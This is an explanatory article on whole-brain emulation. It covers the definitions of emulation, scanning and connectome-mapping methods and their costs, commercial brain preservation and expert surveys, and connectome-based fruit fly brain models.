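# Whole-brain emulation and uploaded minds: feasibility, personal identity and social consequences

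## What a whole-brain emulation is

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in great detail, build a software model from the scan and run the model, which should then behave much as the original brain did. Emulating a human brain would produce an emulated person, a program that acts with the memories, skills and character of a particular human being. The term applies whether or not that program would be conscious or would be the same person. Nobody is near doing this. In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, Muir (2026) thought that scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal within several years and that human emulation might come within our lifetime.

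*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) traces the idea to speculation in a 1929 book by the physicist J. D. Bernal, who imagined artificial parts gradually replacing brain cells without a break in consciousness. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made the first careful technical study in 1989. Around the same time, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularised the idea. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, describes a patient who lies awake while a robot surgeon models the top layer of the brain in software. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the model and should feel no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop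 on what an emulation would require, deliberately leaving out ethics, economics and personal identity. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap the following year, and researchers still use its definitions.

### The parts of a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Each neuron collects signals from other cells on branching fibres. When their combined effect is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a longer fibre called an axon. The spike travels along the axon to synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences another. Some synapses make the next cell more likely to fire and others make it less likely, and they vary in strength. A human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, according to the McGovern Institute, a brain research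 centre at MIT.

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first one in 1986, for *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They have since mapped the adult fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, but no mammal.

A connectome shows a brain at one moment, but a living brain keeps changing. Its synapses strengthen or weaken with use, new ones grow and old ones disappear. Brains learn and remember through these changes, which are called plasticity. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, change how whole groups of neurons respond to their inputs, so the same wiring can behave differently in an alert animal and a drowsy one.

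### Emulation and simulation

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation, though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces those causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

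Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, use weather forecasting as a comparison. One program might predict tomorrow's temperature from statistics about previous days, and another by calculating how the air will move. Both may get tomorrow right, but the second should cope better with conditions nobody has recorded before. Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the diarist's brain. An emulation would find the memory itself or report that there was none.

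Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. A system has a state x that changes at each step by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one pairing of the two systems' states.

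The strict definition fails for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until two runs have nothing in common. As few as three connected neurons can be chaotic, so by that standard no one could even simulate a brain, let alone emulate it. The roadmap therefore relaxes the standard. Brains work despite their own noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original brain might have behaved. An emulation has to do something that its source person (the person whose brain the researchers scanned) could have done, but it does not have to predict what that person will actually do.

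How much biology must a model contain before the word applies? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the survey, set five requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation:

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome, down to the synapses, constrains its wiring;
- it distinguishes between types of cell;
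- it represents each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit without any shape that adds up its inputs and fires;
- it runs at the timescale of spikes.

The threshold for calling a model "whole brain" is somewhat arbitrary. The survey sets it at 90% of the neurons, while the website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 has a little over 127,000 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or about 91%, so it meets the survey's threshold but not the website's.

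The five requirements leave out plasticity and neuromodulators, so a model could qualify as a minimal brain emulation without ever learning anything. Such a model would be a poor copy of a human being. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a plain-language companion to the survey, requires much more of a "biologically faithful" emulation: neurons divided into many compartments, full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulator systems, non-neural cells and a virtual body. This longer list is surely closer to what an emulated person would need.

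In the survey, faithfulness is a measure of how closely a model's predictions match a biological reference. A model can meet the minimal criteria and still predict badly, for instance if the scan missed some of the synapses. Linssen and Koene point out that if synapses hold memories, such omissions could show up as amnesia in an emulated person. They want developers to test both the activity of the model's neurons and the emulated person's performance across a wide range of skills. They also doubt that anyone will easily reduce the results to a single score, since people will disagree about which losses matter most.

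Matching behaviour alone is a weak test of emulation. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming and feeding, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Programmers had already written the walking and grooming routines into the fly's simulated body, and the brain model only switched them on and off. The Foundation argued that even a random signal could make such a body look like a fly. The Foundation has an interest here, since it is developing its own tests for emulations, but its objection follows from the definitions above, because a walk produced by the body is no evidence about the brain.

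### Uploading

Uploading means emulating a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from a "species generic" emulation, which would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being a copy of anybody. An individual emulation must resemble its source's brain more than any other brain and keep most of that person's memories and skills.

Several technologies that people confuse with uploading do none of this. Brain-inspired AI uses general ideas from neuroscience, such as networks of simple units with adjustable connections, without copying the wiring of any particular brain. A brain-computer interface reads signals from a living brain or writes signals into it, but the brain still does the thinking. A persona model is an AI model that imitates a person from their writings, interviews or recordings, like the diary model above, and it contains nothing taken from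 the person's brain.

### Levels of detail

What counts as an emulation under these definitions depends on the chosen level of detail. The neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a scale of these levels at the 2007 workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for the roadmap. Each level from 5 to 10 includes everything in the level before it and adds further detail.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
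|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as working units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes of individual neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each cell |
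| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds protein concentrations and gene activity |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Adds the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

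Models lower in the table require less understanding of how the mind works but far more data. To build a model at level 1, someone has to know what each part of the brain computes and how the parts combine into thought. That takes relatively little data, but the data are extremely complex because they consist of the contents of mental processes. Near the bottom, the modeller needs only physics and chemistry, much of which scientists understand well, and an immense quantity of simple facts about which molecule is where. Computing demands also rise steeply down the table, and level 11 may be impossible, perhaps because quantum physics limits what any scan could capture.

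The middle levels avoid both extremes but are still difficult. Linssen and Koene note that every extra variable in a model needs a value, either measured directly or found by fitting the model to data, and that fitting time rises drastically as variables are added. Finer detail reduces the need for a theory of the mind but not the need for knowledge of cells.

An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that coarser models would do, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9. The poll was quick and the group small, so this is weak evidence, but nobody has settled the question since. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues list which biological details a faithful emulation needs among the field's main unsolved problems. Their own minimal emulation uses point neurons, which places it at level 4, the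 coarse end of the workshop's range.

All of this assumes that a suitable level exists. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on every detail at smaller scales. Computers have it, which is why software can imitate an old games console without modelling the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting them requires calculating the small eddies as well as the large ones. Brains may or may not have it. For example, a common variant of one human gene affects how fast the brain breaks down dopamine, and with it people's working memory. A level 4 model leaves out dopamine chemistry, but if scale separation holds there, adjusting the properties of the model's neurons will reproduce the effect. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if scale separation fails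 at every practical level.

### Human-level ability without designing a mind

If the brain's human-level ability comes from its parts, their connections and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, then a model with the same parts, connections and rules should have it too. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that nobody would need to know why the arrangement works. The modellers would still need to know which details to copy, just as a scribe copying a text in a language he cannot read must be able to tell letters from stains.

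The disagreement is over that proviso. The McGovern Institute describes emulation as requiring scientists to map the brain's circuits and understand the unique function of each, which sounds much harder. The roadmap partly agrees, saying that researchers need enough theory to know which data matter and some grasp of how a healthy brain behaves overall to test the result. But it holds that emulation depends mainly on knowing how a synapse changes the voltage of the next cell, rather than what a patch of cortex is for.

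The route also assumes that a computer can calculate what the brain's parts do, at least where this affects behaviour, with a practical amount of hardware. It further assumes that modelling the brain and some parts of the body is enough, without modelling every organ. The argument does not have to settle whether an emulation would be conscious. The roadmap lists an emulation that could fill an ordinary human job as a separate achievement from one with subjective experience, and says that only the second needs strong philosophical assumptions.

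### Scan, translate, run

The roadmap divides the work into three steps. First, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image all of it in enough detail to show the synapses. This process destroys the tissue. Second, software turns the images into a model by correcting distortions, tracing each neuron from one image to the next, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating the strength of each connection. The model consists of a database of the brain's parts and equations for how they behave. Third, a computer runs the model, connected to a simulated or robotic body and an environment, because a brain cut off from all sensation would not behave normally.

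Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could work out how the parts function from the scan itself, but they marked this as one of the plan's main uncertainties, and it still is. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing connectomes, show the wiring but very little of the chemistry that sets how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore add recordings of activity in living brains to mapping and modelling, both to set the model's parameters and to check its predictions. But recording is harder to scale up than mapping. They expect recording single neurons across a whole mammal brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so a human emulation would have to get most of its information from preserved tissue.

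## Preserving and scanning a human brain

A human emulation would have to draw mostly on preserved tissue, so a lot depends on how finely researchers can image that tissue. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, specialists in connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, want each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, to be 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 20 nanometres, a human brain contains about 150 billion billion voxels, roughly the number of pixels in a map of the Earth's whole surface with one pixel every two millimetres.

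### From tissue to wiring diagram

Preservation starts with fixation. Technicians pump a chemical, usually an aldehyde, through the brain's blood vessels, a process called perfusion. The chemical links neighbouring proteins together, which holds the cells in place and stops them decaying. The technicians then remove the brain, cut it into blocks and stain the blocks with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out under an electron beam.

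Next, a machine shaves each block into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs them. Some microscopes send electrons through the section. Others scan its surface, or scan the face of the block and then remove a thin layer to expose the next. The fastest microscopes use 91 beams at once. An axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if each covers a depth of 20 nanometres, and a single torn or missing section can interrupt the tracing.

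Software then lines up the images and traces the neurons through them. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the flood-filling networks their team at Google uses, which start from a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object. The software can still split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons into one, and human proofreaders have to find and correct these errors.

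In mammals, proofreading is the biggest bottleneck in time and money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting the nearby axon branches of one mouse pyramidal neuron, a cortical cell that is among the hardest to trace, takes about 40 hours. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At 3.5 hours each, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about 150 million people.

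### What each method can see

Electron-microscope images do not show which signalling chemical a synapse releases or which receptor proteins it contains. Gap junctions, tiny channels that carry current directly between some neurons, are also hard to find.

Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, can supply some of this information. Researchers embed a thin slice of fixed brain in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart. If the slice becomes 20 times wider, two points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 400 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Researchers can also attach dyed antibodies to particular proteins to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones or to identify gap junctions. In 2025, a version called LICONN traced neurons in mouse tissue about as accurately as the best electron microscopy, using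 a fairly inexpensive standard microscope.

The antibodies reveal only the proteins they target, and researchers have managed to label about 20 in the same tissue. Large samples also tend to swell unevenly, which distorts the wiring. LICONN is also slow, taking 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

Protein barcodes are meant to make neurons easier to trace. A virus carries genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron produces a random subset of them. Antibodies then show which markers a fragment of axon contains, so software can match it to the rest of its neuron even across a damaged section. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are about 33 million possible codes. Thousands of neurons in a human brain would share each code, but Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons would connect directly to another neuron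 with the same one. A fragment's position would help to resolve many of those cases.

Delivery is the weak point of barcoding, because viruses injected into the blood reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the markers, so barcoding would not help with brains already in storage.

X-rays pass through much thicker pieces of tissue, which would reduce cutting. The international SYNAPSE consortium plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses. Other groups have resolved single synapses with X-rays in small, specially prepared samples. This imaging needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that scientists in many fields compete to use.

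### What researchers have mapped so far

Only small animals have complete connectomes.

| Animal | Part mapped | Neurons | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | Whole nervous system | About 300 | First completed in 1986; about ten maps now exist |
| Fruit fly, female | Whole brain | About 140,000 | Completed in 2024 |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 | Published in September 2026 |
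| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain | No final count yet | Imaged several times; proofreading continues |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons fully proofread |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | About 16,000 | 104 neurons proofread on release in 2024 |

The worm map was a composite of several animals, and John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced it by hand. For the 2024 map of a female fly, Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million electron-microscope images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Bock plans to offer the method to researchers with smaller projects who lack the equipment.

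The male fly connectome, published in *Cell*, took a decade of work led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, with Google as a partner. It is the largest connectome by number of neurons and contains 125 million synaptic connections. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which partly explains why it has more neurons than the female connectome. Januszewski and Jain say that checking and labelling a fly's neurons still takes years of human effort, even with AI doing the tracing. Another group recently released a map of a female's brain and nerve cord together, so biologists can start to measure how much the wiring varies between individuals.

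Researchers will probably map a zebrafish brain next. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can record a fish's brain activity before preserving and slicing the brain. Google's team has released a preliminary dataset that combines these steps for one fish, and expects a fully proofread map to follow. Current mouse projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse's brain. The data from the human sample, which surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient, took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

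### What a human connectome would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices and that recent zebrafish work has cost roughly $100 per neuron, a 165-fold fall over some four decades. Mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $1.4 quadrillion at the worm's price and $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price. Mapping them for $1 billion would require the price to fall about another 8,600-fold, to just over one cent per neuron.

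Even this comparison understates the difficulty of scanning a human brain, because human neurons are larger and more spread out. A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, while the human sample of similar size had about 16,000. The human sample therefore needed several times as much imaging per neuron.

Asimov Press reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, expected a full mouse connectome to take up to 17 years. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million, and proofreading would add $7 to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing the same Wellcome study, put proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion". By either estimate, proofreading would cost far more than imaging.

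Asimov Press now estimates that mapping a whole mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million. Expanding the tissue would let cheaper light microscopes replace electron microscopes, and barcodes that label individual neurons would make them easier to trace. Another advance is PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google released in 2025. It generates many ways of joining neuron fragments, then selects those that look most like real neurons. Its developers reported an 84-fold gain in proofreading speed.

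That estimate looks optimistic. PATHFINDER's gain came on high-quality electron-microscope images, whereas the cheaper plan relies on light microscopes, and nobody has yet barcoded a whole mammalian brain. At PATHFINDER's rate of about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take more than seven million hours. If a proofreader earning $10 an hour had to supervise throughout, wages alone would use up about three-quarters of the budget. Barcodes might remove much of that work if they can reach nearly all the neurons. Even at $100 million, a mouse connectome would cost about $1.40 per neuron, more than 100 times what a $1 billion human project could spend per neuron.

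Machine time is as large an obstacle as money. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes running continuously would need about four years to image a mouse brain at 10 nanometres, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing within a decade would require 19,000 machines costing between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and only a handful of laboratories have several. These figures are based on each machine capturing 200 million voxels a second after allowing for downtime, which is the top of the realistic range. At the bottom of the range, imaging would take twice as long.

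Scanning a human brain with expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed would take even longer, around 900,000 microscope-years. But LICONN used a basic microscope. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already capture voxels about 56 times faster, although not finely enough to trace every axon. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's detail, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years, assuming one round of staining is enough. Each extra round of labelling and imaging would add to the total.

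Storage is a smaller problem. Scanning a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of raw data, compared with roughly 16 zettabytes of total digital storage worldwide in 2025. Existing software can compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes. Large data centres can already hold several exabytes each.

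### Why the brain has to be dead

No known method could take such pictures inside a living person. Even the sharpest MRI scans of brain activity resolve only about a tenth of a millimetre, thousands of times too coarse. Light microscopes cannot separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, and they lose sharpness within the first millimetre or so of brain tissue, which scatters light. Expansion microscopy gets around the 250-nanometre limit, but only by soaking the tissue in gel and pulling its molecules apart. Electrons can pass through only very thin sections. X-rays penetrate far enough, but the doses needed for fine detail damage the tissue.

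Electrodes can record single spikes in a living human brain, but one probe picks up only about 100 neurons at a time, and it detects their activity rather than their wiring. Any method would also have to cope with movement, because a living brain pulses with every heartbeat and breath. Some synapses change within minutes, so a scan lasting years would combine many different states of the same brain. Scanning a living brain may still be possible, but it would require a signal that can carry petabytes of detail out of the skull without harming the tissue, and nobody has identified one.

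### Preserving a brain after death

No one can yet scan a whole human brain, so some people want theirs stored until someone can. The leading technique, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, combines the chemical fixation used in connectomics with cooling. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) describes how Nectome, an Oregon company, does this. About ten minutes after the heart stops, technicians insert a catheter, flush out the blood and pump in fixative. They then add a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze that replaces the water in the tissue so that ice crystals don't tear the cells, and cool the brain to about −32 °C for storage.

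Researchers at the company 21st Century Medicine published the technique in 2015 after trying it on rabbits and pigs. In 2018 it won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation, whose rules required entrants to preserve the pattern of synaptic connections throughout a large mammal's brain. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* includes some of the electron-microscope pictures of the winning pig brain. But in the early experiments, the animals were under anaesthetic and their hearts were still beating when the procedure began, so their brains had oxygen until the fixative arrived.

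No country is known to allow preservation to begin while a person is still alive. According to *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, a post from Nectome, a terminally ill client swallows the drugs prescribed for an assisted death, and the law allows preservation to start only after the client is declared dead. By then, lack of oxygen has begun to damage the brain, and blood clots can stop the fixative from reaching parts of it.

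Nectome has therefore tested the procedure on pigs whose hearts had already stopped. In a March 2026 preprint, company co-founder Aurelia Song and colleagues reported that synapses stayed intact if perfusion began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, according to Future Timeline (2026). The result is relevant to assisted deaths, which people can schedule, but would help few people who die unexpectedly. It also comes from a company that sells the procedure.

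Results from human brains are less encouraging. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a case in which pathologists removed a woman's brain about 20 hours after her death and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. Synapses were still visible in a tiny sample from the back of the brain, but the surrounding tissue was full of small holes. *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion* (Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues, 2026) reports on three human donors and a dog. Scans suggested that the fluid pumped through the brains had spread well, but an electron microscope showed shrunken cell branches and distorted membranes that were not visible on the scans. The researchers blamed dehydrating chemicals in the fluid, which a better recipe might avoid.

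Cryoprotectant can also soak into a brain that has already been removed and fixed. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for this. An earlier version of the work, *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, gives about ten months as the time the chemicals need to spread evenly through a human brain. Tissue frozen too soon showed signs of ice damage.

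In 2018, about 25 people, including OpenAI's chief executive, paid Nectome a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. At the time, the company expected to begin preservation while the client was still alive, and a co-founder compared the experience to physician-assisted suicide. Nectome now offers to preserve the whole body as well as the brain, after legal death, with the aim of "eventual future revival", according to its post *Less Dead*.

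According to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?*, Nectome announced in November 2026 that it planned to start serving people in mid-January 2027. It had sold about 50 preservations in advance for a total of $1.3 million and raised about $3 million from investors. The service does not include scanning or uploading, and the company does not guarantee that anyone will recover their memories. Harms, who bought two preservations, reports early prices as low as $20,000 in *Nectome* but warns of severe uncertainties, including whether the business will succeed. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical preservation at $45,000 for a brain and $100,000 for the whole body.

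### Whether preserved structure keeps memories

Preserving a brain is useful for uploading only if the person's memories survive when all brain activity stops. In a 2024 review, *Structural brain preservation*, Andrew McKenzie and colleagues argue that long-term memories survive. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories and personality largely intact. Some avalanche victims have also recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain. Short-term memories are probably less durable.

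These cases show that long-term memory does not need continuous activity. They are weaker evidence about fixed brains, because the patients' own tissue started working again. An aldehyde-fixed brain cannot be expected to do that, so someone would have to read the memories from its structure. Nobody has yet done this for a complex memory in any animal.

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of whom study the physical traces of memory. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of synapses, rather than in finer molecular details. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a brain successfully preserved with aldehydes and cold would retain enough information to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories.

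Answers on decoding a single memory clustered around 10% and around 75%, so relatively few neuroscientists may hold a view near the median. Memory specialists gave a median of 30%, against 50% for the other neuroscientists, but there were so few specialists that the difference could easily be due to chance. The median chance that a preserved brain could in theory support an emulation with the original's long-term memory was 40%, almost the same as for decoding a single memory, although an emulation would need far more information. This rose to 62% if researchers had also made detailed recordings from that individual's brain cells.

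Physicians are more doubtful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American doctors to imagine an elderly patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with biopsies showing intact structure down to the synapses. The doctors gave a median probability of 25.5% that a significant amount of the information behind the patient's long-term memory and personality remained, so that revival might one day be possible. Asked more generally whether preservation could lead to revival, 47% found it implausible and 28% found it plausible.

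Neither survey is strong evidence that preservation works. Only 7% of the general neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists whom the researchers reached replied, and most physicians have no special knowledge of how brains store memories. The same three researchers ran both surveys and have a stake in the subject: Emil Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. Both surveys also told respondents to assume excellent preservation, but the human brains examined so far have not been that well preserved. Some physicians also commented that a revived patient might not be the same person, even if the brain's structure had been well preserved.

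## Turning a wiring diagram into a working brain model

Even a perfect wiring diagram would show how many synapses connect two neurons but not how strongly each synapse affects the receiving cell, how much input that cell needs before it fires, how quickly the effect fades, or how these values change with experience. Modellers have to take the values from other experiments, assume them, or adjust them until the model behaves sensibly. Their choices matter because two circuits with identical wiring can work quite differently.

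Fruit flies offer the best test of how well a brain model built from wiring alone can work. Biologists have the connectome of the whole fly brain, and they can switch particular types of neuron on or off in a living fly and watch what it does.

### An equation for a neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, treated every neuron in the fly's brain as the same simple device, a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Input from other cells raises the neuron's voltage, the voltage constantly leaks back towards its resting value, and if it climbs high enough the neuron spikes. Three rules describe this, where v is the neuron's voltage and g is the push it is currently getting from other neurons, both in millivolts (mV):

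- dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T
- dg/dt = −g / τ
- g increases by w each time an upstream neuron spikes

The resting voltage, V_rest, is −52 mV. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage responds. τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly a push dies away. The weight w is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two cells, and it is negative if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes, drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

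A resting neuron therefore has to rise by 7 mV. Dividing 7 by 0.275 suggests that 26 synapses would be enough, but that is true only if their push never fades. In the model, most of the push has gone before the voltage has had time to respond. If N synapses each deliver one spike at the same instant, g jumps to 0.275N, and solving the equations gives

v − V_rest = (0.275N / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)), with t in milliseconds.

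In the model, the voltage change from one synapse peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 15.7% of the original input, or only about 0.043 mV. About 162 excitatory synapses must act at once, with no inhibition, to make a resting neuron fire. The average neuron in this connectome receives roughly 360 synapses, so a single volley will rarely make it fire. Neurons mostly fire because their inputs keep spiking, and about 51 synapses, each active 100 times a second, are enough.

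Shiu and colleagues fitted only the 0.275 mV. They chose it so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other constants come from earlier experiments and models of flies. Each neuron in the model excites or inhibits others according to which chemical it releases, which software had predicted from the electron-microscope images.

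### What the fly model got right

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar sensors, between 45 and 455 of its 127,400 neurons responded, depending on how fast the sensors fired. These included all ten cell types that earlier experiments had linked to feeding. Activating eight of those ten in the model also made MN9 fire, as expected.

The team then tested new predictions in live flies. For the largest test, they used flies with a light-sensitive protein in one chosen type of neuron, so that red light switched on those cells. They did this for 106 cell types and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. But because only 14 types lifted the proboscis, predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92.

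Other tests were harder to pass by guessing. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from drinking very sweet liquid. Experiments on live flies confirmed both predictions. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one by 103 synapses and the other by 78. Although these direct connections suggest that both groups should activate the cell, only the first did so in the model, because the second also excites three neurons that inhibit it. Live flies showed the same difference, but nobody has confirmed the explanation by silencing those three neurons.

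Overall, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiment, or 84% without the large test of 106 cell types. Accuracy was still 88% when the modellers raised the fitted constant by 30%, and 85% when they lowered it by 30%. The results were more sensitive to the assumed effect of glutamate, a signalling chemical that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When the modellers switched it from inhibitory to excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

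Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by silencing another inhibitory cell. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that seems to work partly through neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals outside ordinary synapses. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. Their 91% figure mostly covers yes-or-no answers about which neurons matter in two reflexes, so it measures something narrower than a fly's behaviour.

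### Training the missing numbers

Another way to fill the gaps is to train the model on a task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They used the connectome to set which of the model's 45,669 neurons were connected and how many synapses each connection had. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a response time for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. They adjusted these with standard machine-learning methods until the network could estimate movement in clips from an animated film.

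They trained the networks without recordings of brain activity, so they could test them against published recordings. The predictions mostly agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual cells respond to light getting brighter and others to it getting darker. The researchers trained 50 versions of the network, and the typical prediction of the ten that performed best was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The best version was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that the fly's T4 and T5 cells detect motion. A network with the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still got the light and dark preferences right, but it predicted the direction of motion poorly.

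Good performance on the task did not guarantee the right mechanism. In some trained networks, one subtype of T4 cell responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others, the same cells responded to downward motion. The two groups had almost identical average errors on the film clips, 5.297 and 5.316, so only a recording from a real fly could show which was correct. A single recording can help identify the right responses for several cell types, because in the networks with the right T4 response, two other cell types also responded correctly.

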